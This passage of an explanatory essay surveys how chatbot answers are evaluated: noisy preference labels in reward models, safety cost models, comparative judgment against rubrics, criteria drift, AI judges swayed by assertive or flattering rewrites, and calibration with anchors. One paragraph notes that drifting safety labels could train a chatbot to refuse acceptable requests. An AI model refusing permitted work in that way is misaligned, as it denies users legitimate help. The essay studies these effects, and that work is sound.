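| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

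About a third of the reasons fit the original choice, so some participants probably remembered it and didn't notice or mention that the page was wrong. Only the 21% clearly accepted the swapped answer. The experiment shows that explanations are a poor check on preference data, but because it didn't ask people to judge the same pair again, it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary or influenced by other answers.

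### How wrong labels affect a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the Anthropic dataset's 160,800 training pairs, with up to half of the labels reversed. Wu reversed the labels deliberately rather than using the participants' swapped choices. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

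The gaps between scores shrank much faster. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger one. Suppose 75% of people prefer one answer to another. If 10% of the labels are reversed, the recorded share falls to 70%, and if 30% are reversed, it falls to 60%. Most labels still favor the preferred answer, so accuracy hardly changes, but the score gap that fits the labels falls from 1.10 to 0.85 and then to 0.41.

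Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half of the training labels were wrong, the chosen answers were no better than randomly chosen ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. This was expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The faulty reward model gave its choices higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, but this would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

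Mistakes did more damage in close cases. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model disagreed with the original one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. The first result probably overstates the damage unsure raters would do, because reversing every close pair teaches the opposite preference, while raters who guess would be right about half the time. Close cases still matter because they become more common as the models improve.

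### Collecting pairs from better and better models

Developers often collect preference data in rounds. Raters compare answers from the current chatbot, the developers train a better one, and raters compare answers from the new one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this process, in which Anthropic trained new chatbots and reward models roughly every week. Meta also collected preferences in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023).

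Both companies had good reason to keep collecting data, because a reward model trained only on mediocre answers has little basis for scoring excellent ones. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward model was less reliable at high scores, where it had little data. Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy falls quickly if it isn't trained on answers from the latest chatbot.

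But the meaning of "preferred" changes from round to round. Suppose the two answers in a typical pair are worth 2 and 4 out of ten in the first round, and 7 and 9 in the fifth. Both pairs get the same label and have the same difference in quality. The rejected answer in the fifth round is much better than the preferred answer in the first, but comparisons within each round can't show this. As with groups of models on a leaderboard, only comparisons across rounds can show how large the gap between rounds is. For example, a developer could have raters compare a saved first-round answer with a fifth-round answer to the same prompt.

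The qualities that decide people's choices may also change as models improve. If early answers often contain mistakes, people mostly choose the more accurate one, but once both answers are usually accurate, they choose mostly on tone, length and layout. A reward model trained only on the later pairs would have few examples of people rejecting false answers, so it helps to keep the early pairs in the training data. Anthropic did this by mixing each new batch with the older ones.

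Better answers also tend to be harder to tell apart. Meta's raters marked how much better the preferred answer was, and the share of pairs in which they saw a negligible difference or were unsure grew over successive batches. Distinguishing a preference from an even split typically takes about 15 votes if 75% of people prefer one answer, but nearly 400 if 55% do. Meta used the raters' marks to train the reward model to give a larger score gap when the difference was clear. This gives the model more information about score gaps but none about the overall level of the scores.

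Researchers have since disagreed about how much the source of the paired answers matters. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs from two weaker models, treating the answer from a 3-billion-parameter model as better than the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Across a set of 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose makers had used much stronger models to prepare the data. This suggests that a stronger model can learn from a consistent difference between two weak answers. Pan and colleagues, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), instead found that the quality of the preferred answers matters most and the quality of the rejected ones much less.

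Both findings could hold under different conditions, since a model may learn from a weak pair and still learn more from a strong one. Either way, developers who want to reuse old preference data need to know which models wrote the answers, and the label "A is better than B" doesn't include that information.

### Adding a separate judgment of safety

Developers can supply the missing level by asking a second question about each answer. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind researchers did this for the chatbot Sparrow. They wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgments to train a model that estimates the probability that a rule was broken, and combined it with a reward model based on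 preferences. Unlike a preference score, a 90% probability that an answer breaks a rule is meaningful without comparison to another answer.

Meta's raters chose the better answer in each pair and also recorded which answers were safe. In Meta's safety data, both answers were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in the remaining 18%. Without the safety labels, more than four-fifths of these pairs would have given no direct information about what separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

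*Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) builds such a boundary into the training. Raters say which answer is more helpful, which is more harmful, and whether each answer is harmful at all. The researchers fit a reward model to the judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model, C, to the judgments of harm. For each pair, the cost model's loss is:

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

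Each s is +1 if raters called that answer harmful and −1 if they called it harmless. The first term is the usual loss for a pair. The other two penalise the model for assigning a negative cost to a harmful answer or a positive cost to a harmless one.

The safety terms remove the freedom to add a constant, so the loss can now separate a pair of harmful answers from a pair of harmless ones. Suppose raters call both answers harmful and the model gives them costs of 2 and 1. The two safety terms add up to about 0.44. If the model subtracts 3 from both costs, they become −1 and −2. The difference between them is still 1, so the first term doesn't change, but the safety terms now add up to about 3.44.

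Dai and colleagues then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below zero. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test fell from 53% to 2.5%. A limit on the average still allows some harmful answers if enough others have very low costs.

Later projects have made the safety judgments more detailed or had AI models make them. In 2024, some of the same researchers released PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers with labels for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had an AI model check answers for specific features, such as whether a refusal lectures the user, and added the result to the reward.

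But a safety label is an absolute rating, so it can be vulnerable to the judgment shifts that pairwise comparisons partly avoid. As training makes harmful answers rare, raters may widen or narrow what they count as harmful, as people did with the blue dots. The cost model's zero point would then move, and the chatbot might learn to refuse requests that earlier raters would have accepted, or to answer requests it should refuse. Raters' choices about which answer is more harmful might look the same in every round, so a developer would have to examine the safety labels to notice the shift.

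## Are absolute rubrics better than side-by-side comparison?

Preference data don't show how good either answer is, and the safety labels added to provide this information can shift as the pool changes. When evaluators test models, side-by-side comparison is usually better for finding a small difference between two of them, but only an absolute judgment can show whether either is good enough. A rubric makes that judgment easier to check, but raters can still change their standards as they read.

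### The case for comparison

Exam researchers have debated this question for more than twenty years. In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) proposed replacing marks with comparative judgment, in which examiners repeatedly decide which of two pieces of work is better and a Bradley–Terry model turns their decisions into scores.

The main argument for side-by-side comparison is that examiners don't need to share a scale. Suppose a strict examiner would give two essays 9 and 11 out of 20, and a lenient one would give them 13 and 15. If the strict examiner marks only the better essay and the lenient one marks only the weaker, the weaker essay gets the higher mark, 13 to 11. Either examiner would have picked the better essay in a direct comparison.

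*Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) tested the method on 564 geography essays about river floods. Each of 23 teachers and examiners made about 150 comparisons, so each essay appeared in about 12. The judges had short statements of what matters in geography instead of a mark scheme. The resulting scores had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error.

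Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) compared the two formats in *MOS vs. AB* by repeating 113 of Google's listening tests. In some tests, listeners heard one synthetic voice and scored each clip from 1 to 5. In others, they heard two voices and marked which sounded better and by how much. For 40 pairs of voices, the researchers had both a direct comparison and a separate average score for each voice.

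| Result | Correlation between the first and the repeated test |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison of two voices | 0.975 |
| Average score of one voice | 0.956 |
| Difference between the separate scores of two voices | 0.835 |

The separate scores were repeatable, but the differences between them were less repeatable. When listeners repeated a test, a voice's average typically moved by 0.068 points. If two voices' averages move independently, the gap between them moves about 1.4 times as far, or nearly 0.1 points. That could reverse the order of two voices whose true scores are 0.05 points apart.

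Direct comparison had the greatest advantage for similar voices. When the researchers paired each voice with a random one instead, the correlation for differences rose to 0.945. The evidence is also weaker for the order of the gaps than for their size, because the margins of error on the two formats' rank correlations overlap.

Scores from tests with only one voice didn't fall noticeably over the year. Listeners in these tests never heard a stronger competitor. When speech researchers have retested old voices beside better ones, the old voices' scores have fallen.

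### How much of the advantage is real?

Whitehouse and Pollitt's figure of 0.97 is probably too high because of how their software chose the pairs. After the first few rounds, it mostly paired essays with similar scores, since judges learn little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one. This is called adaptive comparative judgment. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate the usual measure of reliability, which can be written as:

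reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the scores / variance of the scores)

Even random decisions could produce a reliability above 0.8, probably because adaptive pairing makes lucky essays look outstanding. Suppose judges toss a coin to choose between equally good essays. If there are eight essays and the software pairs winners with winners for three rounds, one essay ends with three wins, the last over an essay that had also won twice. Beating such an opponent raises its score more in the model. If the software then keeps pairing the top essay with other high scorers, it rarely meets the bottom ones, which would beat it half the time. The variance of the scores rises, and the formula gives a high reliability.

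Real essays show a similar pattern. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) analysed 150 English essays by 16-year-olds that two groups of examiners had compared. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing, yet the scores from random pairs predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments slightly better. If adaptive pairing had removed most of the random error, its scores should have predicted those results better.

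Benton and Gallacher then asked whether putting two essays next to each other improves people's judgment. Another 17 examiners had marked every essay in the ordinary way. For each real comparison, the researchers looked up the marks that one of these examiners had given the two essays and counted the higher mark as a win. Scores built from these simulated comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as scores from the real comparisons did.

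The benefit therefore seems to come from combining many judgments and analysing them with a statistical model. Random comparison did better than a single mark per essay, but almost half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted the marks for each examiner's strictness and use of the scale.

Comparison also took longer overall. One comparison took 3.5 minutes, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while Benton and Gallacher estimate that marking an essay took about 7 minutes. But the comparison scores used about 13 judgments per essay, or more than 20 minutes. Those scores predicted other results about as well as the average of two marks, which took about 14 minutes. AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, a guide from an English exam board, also concludes that the method still takes too much time and too many resources to be a practical replacement for exam marking.

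Camp and colleagues' result is compatible with the result of the essay study. The speech researchers compared two separate tests, in which one voice may have had stricter listeners than the other. In the essay study, every examiner marked every essay, so the researchers could correct for strictness. When the same raters score all the outputs, much of the statistical reason for preferring side-by-side comparison disappears. Chatbot evaluators can't always arrange this, especially when thousands of volunteers each judge only a few answers.

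### Can judges agree and still be wrong?

Reliability is whether repeated judgments would give the same result, and validity is whether they measure what the evaluator wants to know. In *Abolishing marksism and rescuing validity* (2009), Pollitt argued that the two are closely connected in comparative judgment. He suggested that if many judges agree that one piece of work is better, their agreement is the best possible evidence of validity.

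Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, give a counterexample from a study in which students and teachers separately compared reports on a chemistry experiment. Scores from the students' comparisons had a reliability of 0.89, and scores from the teachers' comparisons had a reliability of 0.87. But the students prioritized remembering facts and the teachers prioritized explaining the science, so the high agreement within each group did not establish which group was measuring understanding.

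They also question the psychological case for comparison. Its supporters often quote Laming's view that all judgments are comparisons, but leave out his claim that such judgments are "little better than ordinal". Laming thought people were poor at both absolute and comparative judgment, and argued for exam questions that examiners could mark objectively.

The same problem can arise with votes on chatbots. If most voters prefer confident answers and few check the facts, repeating the vote will produce the same winner, with a small margin of error, whether or not that chatbot's answers are true. An evaluator could check for this problem by asking specialists to judge some of the same pairs.

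### The case for rubrics

A chatbot can do better than every other chatbot and still be unfit for its job. If it gives customers the wrong refund policy in one conversation out of ten, a shop needs to know that, even if other chatbots do worse. A rubric can require the correct policy, and a rater can check for it without seeing another answer. This lets an evaluator test a single model. MLCommons does this when it counts a chatbot's safety violations, although most grades in its AILuminate benchmark then depend on comparison with a reference.

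Rubrics also help explain a score. Kelly and colleagues point out that using a mark scheme and monitoring examiners leave an audit trail and give students a way to appeal. A student who loses a university place will want more explanation than that the judges preferred other essays. Pollitt answered that comparative judgment records every comparison, and that judges can make more comparisons if an essay's score is disputed. Kelly and colleagues reply that more comparisons don't guarantee that the judges used appropriate criteria. Whitehouse and Pollitt themselves accept that the lack of visible criteria is a weakness.

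AI developers benefit from explanations too. If raters find that 30% of answers omit a required safety warning, the developers know what to fix, whereas a 45% win rate shows only that people tend to prefer a competitor.

Supporters of comparison object that a rubric can replace an expert's judgment with a crude description of it. An English teacher may recognise good writing without being able to list everything that makes it good. If the rubric rewards varied sentence lengths, a dull essay can earn a point that an excellent one misses. The objection is strongest for open-ended work, where nobody can predict all the ways an answer might succeed. It is much weaker for questions about a drug dose or a refund policy, where the evaluator can state the requirement in advance.

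### When people change the rubric as they read

Writing down the criteria doesn't keep them fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers build automatic checks for GPT-3.5's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The developers gave some of its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down and chose criteria for the checks to apply to every answer.

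Five of the nine developers changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes and reinterpreted existing ones. Two developers had required every item in an answer to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included other words, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers with three items each, 60 contain three proper nouns, 30 contain two, and 10 contain one or none. The same answers would have a pass rate of 60% under the first rule and 90% under the second.

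Such a change can be a judgment shift, so the first model someone tests can shape the criteria for later ones. A developer may accept small faults as normal after starting with an error-prone model, or never think to list a common mistake if the first model was excellent.

Some of these changes are improvements. One developer noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and only then had to decide which was acceptable. People often can't state a criterion fully until they have seen cases that test it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would always settle the criteria, and compare the problem to the one courts face when they keep getting cases that existing rules weren't written to handle.

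Fixed standards also have a drawback. One participant twice gave a thumbs down to an answer that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. An evaluator can avoid this by letting people revise the rubric on a practice set, then finalizing the wording and regrading every answer.

The study was small and had no group that compared answers side by side, so it can't show which format drifts more. Its participants also wrote their own criteria. Raters given a finished rubric have less freedom, but they still have to interpret words such as "clear" and "harmful". In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with shapes, written descriptions and examples didn't stop people from widening a category.

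### Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with side-by-side choices on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. One group of 13 online workers rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the preferred one.

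| Result for people | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on about 59% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie, and only one pair in seven had opposite winners. A seven-point scale easily produces ties, because someone may slightly prefer one answer and still give both a 6. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

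Even people who use the same format often disagree. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's side-by-side choices and the combined choices of three others, counting a tie against a win as half a match. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons in the table is about 63%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one person's choice contains more chance variation than the combined judgment of three. But they suggest that much of the 59% may be ordinary disagreement between people, especially as different people worked in each format. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need the same people to do both tasks, each of them twice.

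Bansal and colleagues tried a third format, which showed two answers together but asked for a rating of each. In 58% of 500 comparisons, these ratings ordered the answers differently from the original ratings, in which each answer was rated alone. This suggests that seeing the other answer matters, not just whether the judge gives a number or picks a winner. They don't say whether people or an AI model gave these ratings. It would also help to know how often two rounds of rating one answer at a time disagree.

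The choice of format affected their conclusions about training. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
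|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

An evaluator who used comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons works about twice as well, but one who used ratings would see no clear difference, because a gap of 0.7 points could easily arise by chance in a test of this size.

### Why people notice different things side by side

Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, explained in the 1990s how seeing two options together can reverse people's preferences. In one of his experiments, people said how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the new-looking one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the new-looking one and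 $27 for the torn one.

Hsee's explanation was that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see both dictionaries, they can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight. A change in how people weight features can change the order of the scores, whereas range-equalizing bias could stretch the scores but wouldn't reorder them.

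The same thing can happen with chatbot answers. A reader can tell that an answer is rude without seeing another, but may not notice that it leaves out an important exception until a second answer mentions it. This may be why relevance ratings for GPT-2's stories fell so far when Karpinska and colleagues showed the stories beside human ones.

Comparison doesn't always draw attention to the more important feature. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, people who compared two answers favoured the more detailed one and found the other dull. People who rated the answers separately marked the detailed one down for being too dense and not following the instructions. In another example, density helped an answer when people rated it separately, but people who compared the answers favoured the more accurate one.

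Most people who use a chatbot read one answer at a time, so separate ratings are closer to their experience. A slightly warmer tone or neater table may win a side-by-side vote but make no difference to someone who never sees the alternative. Comparison is closer to real use when a person is choosing which chatbot to pay for, or when the chatbot offers two drafts.

But an answer can affect users in ways they don't notice. A parent may be satisfied with an answer about a child's fever that leaves out when to call a doctor, and the child could come to harm. An ordinary user's rating of that answer on its own predicts the parent's satisfaction but may not reflect the risk to the child.

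In either format, judges also often don't know why the user asked the question. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gave some judges invented details about the user, such as that the person asking "Is coffee good for you?" has high blood pressure. Human judges who had such details agreed with one another about 3 to 5 percentage points more often. Across the human and AI judges, the details also reduced the share of decisions based on surface features such as style, and in some cases changed which model won.

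These human judges first checked whether each answer met the user's stated needs, then chose the better one. The format therefore combined a rubric with a comparison, and some of the improvement may have come from the checklist rather than from knowing more about the user. An evaluator could use rubrics and comparisons together.

### AI judges

AI models can rate and compare answers too, but they may not respond to the format as people do. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models as judges. After a judge ranked one answer lower, another model rewrote that answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewriting reversed the judges' preference in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

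Some of this steadiness may come from coarse scoring. In another test, the researchers gave the judges pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well but differed in style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. The ties were correct here, but a judge that gives most good answers the same score may also miss small, real differences.

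A further test suggests that separate scoring isn't just insensitive. Two of the judges had to identify which of two answers followed all three of its formatting instructions. Making the faulty answer more assertive caused many more mistakes in direct comparisons, especially when that answer had broken only one or two of the instructions. The accuracy of the separate scores hardly changed.

Other answers in the pool could also affect the AI judges' preferences. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and had the models rank the new set. The two remaining answers switched order in 7 to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the replaced answer's position in the list. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem.

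Using an absolute rubric doesn't remove every effect of presentation. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that even when AI judges use rubrics, the order in which they read material can affect their verdicts (position bias).

The format also mattered when Bansal and colleagues used AI judges. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, close to the figure for people, but they favoured opposite answers in only 9% of pairs because GPT-3.5 gave more ties. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed half the time.

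These results don't show that people are equally easy to distract in a comparison. In Benton and Gallacher's study, the link between an essay's length and its score was about the same whether the score came from comparisons or from marks. But the people comparing the essays were experienced markers of that exam, and casual voters on a website may rely more on length and tone.

### Which format suits which decision?

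Side-by-side comparison is usually the best way to start choosing between two models. A company can put its own questions to both models, hide their names, show the answers in random order and ask staff which they would rather use. Staff should also be able to reject both answers. With only two models, no third model's results can affect the win rate. But the win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is, so a company deciding whether to pay twice as much for it should also check how many more tasks it completes correctly.

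Certifying a minimum standard calls for a rubric. The evaluator should develop it on both good and bad answers from several models, and finalize the wording before grading the model being certified. A high average isn't enough, because a chatbot that meets 95% of the criteria may fail the one that prevents serious harm. A developer in Shankar and colleagues' study similarly said that some criteria allow for failures and others "must absolutely pass". Two raters should grade at least some of the answers independently, so that the certificate doesn't depend on one person's reading of the rubric.

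To track change over several years, an evaluator needs saved answers from the earlier models, whether the evaluation uses rubrics or side-by-side comparison. Exam researchers have compared scripts from different years side by side to study whether standards have changed, and a developer can do the same with old and new answers to the same questions. This shows how often people now prefer the newer answers, but not whether either set is good enough. To find that out, raters can grade both sets against the same rubric. Suppose the old answers passed 80% of the time when they were new, but only 70% of the time when today's raters grade them. A new model that passes 78% of the time has then improved by about 8 points on today's standard, although the published figures of 80% and 78% would suggest a small decline.

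## How can ratings be kept comparable as the models change?

An evaluator can have saved answers graded again to measure how far raters' standards have moved, then use the difference to convert new ratings to the old scale. Exam organisations face a similar problem when they change their questions but want scores to keep their meaning. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) uses "equating" for methods that keep one test's scores on the same scale, and "linking" for relating its scores to other scales. "Linking" is the looser term and suits ratings of AI models better, because a new round with new raters is never exactly equivalent to the old one.

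### Rating old answers again

*Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 to 30 after the organisers change the questions. The new questions may be easier, or the students may be better. Questions that appear in both versions help to separate these explanations. In another example, one group averages 72 out of 100 on the first version of a test, and another group averages 77 on the second. The second group is 10 percentage points ahead on the shared questions but only 5 ahead overall, so its version was probably harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is simplified and that a full analysis could reverse the conclusion.

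Saved answers can play the part of the shared questions. The evaluator mixes some of them into each new round without telling the raters which ones they are. If these answers now get lower ratings, the raters' standard has changed, because the answers haven't. The usual conversion is:

rating on the old scale = old mean + (old spread / new spread) × (new rating − new mean)

The means and spreads (standard deviations) are those of the repeated answers. Suppose these answers once averaged 3.8 with a spread of 0.8, and now average 3.0 with a spread of 1.0. A new chatbot that scores 3.5 converts to 3.8 + (0.8 / 1.0) × (3.5 − 3.0) = 4.2. Someone who compared 3.5 directly with 3.8 would think the chatbot was worse than the repeated answers, although today's raters scored it half a point higher.

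| Rating now | Rating on the old scale | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| 3.0 | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |

The last row converts to more than 5, a rating that nobody could have given in the earlier round.

Adding 0.8 to every rating would be simpler, but it fails if the shift differs between good and bad items. In the speech tests of Cooper and Yamagishi, the weakest systems in a pool lost up to 1.28 points while the best hardly changed. The formula above can correct this pattern if the shift changes steadily from bad items to good ones, but not if it is large in the middle of the scale and small at both ends. An evaluator who repeated only very good and very bad answers would miss a shift in the middle, so the repeated answers should cover the whole range.

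The shared questions should also cover the same subjects as the rest of the test, and Kolen recommends making them a "mini version" of the whole. In Kolen's example, one group of students gets 70% of one type of question right and 80% of another type, and a second group does the reverse. They are equally good on a test with half of each type, but if three-quarters of the shared questions are of the first type, the second group seems 5 points better. Ratings can go wrong in the same way. If raters have become stricter about style but not about accuracy, and most of the repeated answers are essays while most of the new ones are factual, the conversion will raise the new ratings too much.

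More repeated answers make a link more precise. If the change in rating varies by about one point from answer to answer, 100 answers give an average shift with a typical error of 0.1. Errors accumulate when an evaluator links each year only to the year before, and after four links the typical error is 0.2. Kolen suggests linking a new version to two earlier ones as a check. If linking directly to the first year and linking through last year give clearly different conversions, at least one of the links is unreliable.

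Repeated answers also become part of the new pool. Adding weak old answers to a round of strong new ones widens the range of quality, which may raise the ratings of the strong answers. Using the same repeated answers in the same proportion in every round keeps this effect roughly steady.

### Calibration sets in translation

Machine translation researchers use repeated items to compare raters who work at the same time. People rating translations from Hindi and people rating translations from Zulu may never see the same material, so a difference in their scores could come from the translations or from the raters. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a calibration set, a fixed collection of items that every rater scores in addition to their own work.

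Their set had 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and a human translation of the same text. Raters scored how closely the meanings matched, on a five-point scale called XSTS. If the agreed average for the set was 3.0 and a rater's average was 3.2, the rater was too lenient, and the researchers would deduct 0.2 from that rater's other scores. In the main study they calculated one correction for each language pair.

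Some of the corrections were large. The score for translations from Bulgarian into English rose from 3.70 to 4.19, which moved Bulgarian from tenth to seventh among 14 languages, while the score for Slovenian fell from 4.88 to 4.47. Across both directions of translation, the scores' correlation with an automatic measure of quality rose from 0.797 to 0.854. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because automatic measures have faults too and, as Licht and colleagues acknowledge, there are no true scores to check against. The method also assumes that people are as strict when they compare two English sentences as when they compare sentences in two languages.

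A more elaborate correction did slightly worse. It assumed that human translations were equally good in every language, used their scores as a second fixed point, and adjusted the spread of scores as well as the average. The correlation was 0.839, and translations from Georgian received a score of 0.90, below the scale's minimum of 1. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which reports on a much larger Meta project, describes using the simpler idea of a shared calibration set to help judge which language pairs had reached a given level of quality.

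*Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) examines the sets of up to 100 sentences that the WMT conference introduced in 2022. Raters scored each translation from 0 to 100. One English–Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, although most of the others scored some of the same translations below 25.

A shared set also solves the problem Knowles found with standardized scores, where removing a human translation could reorder two systems. In the earlier example of systems A and B, both raters scored C at 40 and D at 50. If the evaluator calculates each rater's mean and spread from C and D alone, A scores 2.12 and B scores 1.41, whether or not anyone rated the human translation.

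Other differences between raters remained. One rater placed nearly every score close to one of the marks on the slider. Another used only the five scores from 83 to 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Moving that person's slider by one point, perhaps six pixels on the screen, changes the standardized score by about 1.3 standard deviations, while the same movement would hardly change the score for most raters.

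Raters also disagreed about which translations were better, and correcting for strictness can't resolve that. The median rank correlation between pairs of English–Japanese raters was only 0.25. Knowles and Lo suggest giving raters clearer instructions about how to use the scale and deliberately choosing a calibration set that includes both good and bad translations.

The set's share of a rater's work depends on how much that person rates. It was about a ninth for a typical English–Japanese rater, but less than 3% for a typical English–Chinese rater.

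To track changes over time, an evaluator can give raters the same calibration set in every round. If raters finish the set before they see any new chatbots, their ratings of it can't reveal a change in standards that the new chatbots cause. Spreading the calibration items through the session avoids this.

### Can fixed references hold the scale still?

Some evaluators show raters fixed examples throughout the test to try to keep their ratings from shifting. Audio engineers do this in a method called MUSHRA, in which listeners score several versions of a recording from 0 to 100. The versions include the unaltered original and one or more deliberately damaged copies, which serve as anchors.

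Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, tested whether a different screen layout would make the score for one version of an audio clip depend less on the other versions in the test. The results also show how far scores can shift when the anchors stay the same. Zieliński made versions of different quality by removing different amounts of the high frequencies from 20 seconds of jazz-rock. Some of the 120 listeners heard 11 mostly good versions and others heard 11 mostly poor ones. Both sets had the same best version, worst version and anchor of middling quality.

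The middling anchor's score differed by 27.3 points between the two sets. The best and worst versions scored about the same in both, and the difference was largest in the middle of the scale. The new layout, which showed listeners one slider at a time instead of several, did not reduce this shift. In an earlier experiment with experienced listeners, Zieliński and colleagues found shifts of up to 22 points.

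Range-frequency theory predicts a shift of nearly this size. Because both sets have the same extremes, the anchor's range value doesn't change. But the anchor outranks two of the other ten versions in the mostly good set and seven of ten in the mostly poor set, so its frequency value rises from 0.2 to 0.7. With equal weight on range and rank, the predicted difference is 25 points, so keeping the extremes the same doesn't remove the effect of rank.

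Anchors are still useful for detecting a shift. If an anchor's score moves, the listeners or the set have changed in some way. Here only an anchor in the middle could have revealed the shift, since the ends did not move. *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* (Zielinski, 2016), a later review of fifteen years of such tests, concludes that the methods are "inherently relative" and advises against treating a score as proof that something is "good" merely because that word appears beside the score on the scale.

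Another option is to have listeners rate one system at a time. Lechler and Balić (2025) did this with speech systems in *MUSHRA-1S*, always beside the same original and anchor. For long-term tracking, they propose rescaling each test so that the original and the anchor keep constant values. In one comparison of four systems, the results were within 0.53 points of those from an ordinary MUSHRA test on the 100-point scale.

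However, the choice of anchor affected which of two systems, Stablecodec and ESC, scored higher. Stablecodec scored lower with a low-quality anchor, which a repeat test confirmed, but higher with a better anchor. Lechler and Balić suspect that the low-quality anchor's particular flaws caused this, but they could not fully explain the result. An evaluator using this method should therefore keep the same anchor for as long as possible. Even then, the voices listeners hear outside the test may make them harder to please.

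A chatbot test could copy this design by showing each new answer beside two saved answers to the same question, one weak and one strong. Every rater would then have the same immediate comparison. Raters would still remember the other new answers they had read, so the evaluator would also need to repeat some answers to check whether their ratings had shifted.

### Choosing an anchor model

Side-by-side tests need fewer comparisons when each model is compared only with a single anchor model. Comparing 22 models in every possible pair on 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons, while comparing each with one anchor takes about 16,000. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) made all 173,250 comparisons with each of five AI judges, then tried each of the 22 models as the anchor to see which gave a ranking close to the one from all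 pairs.

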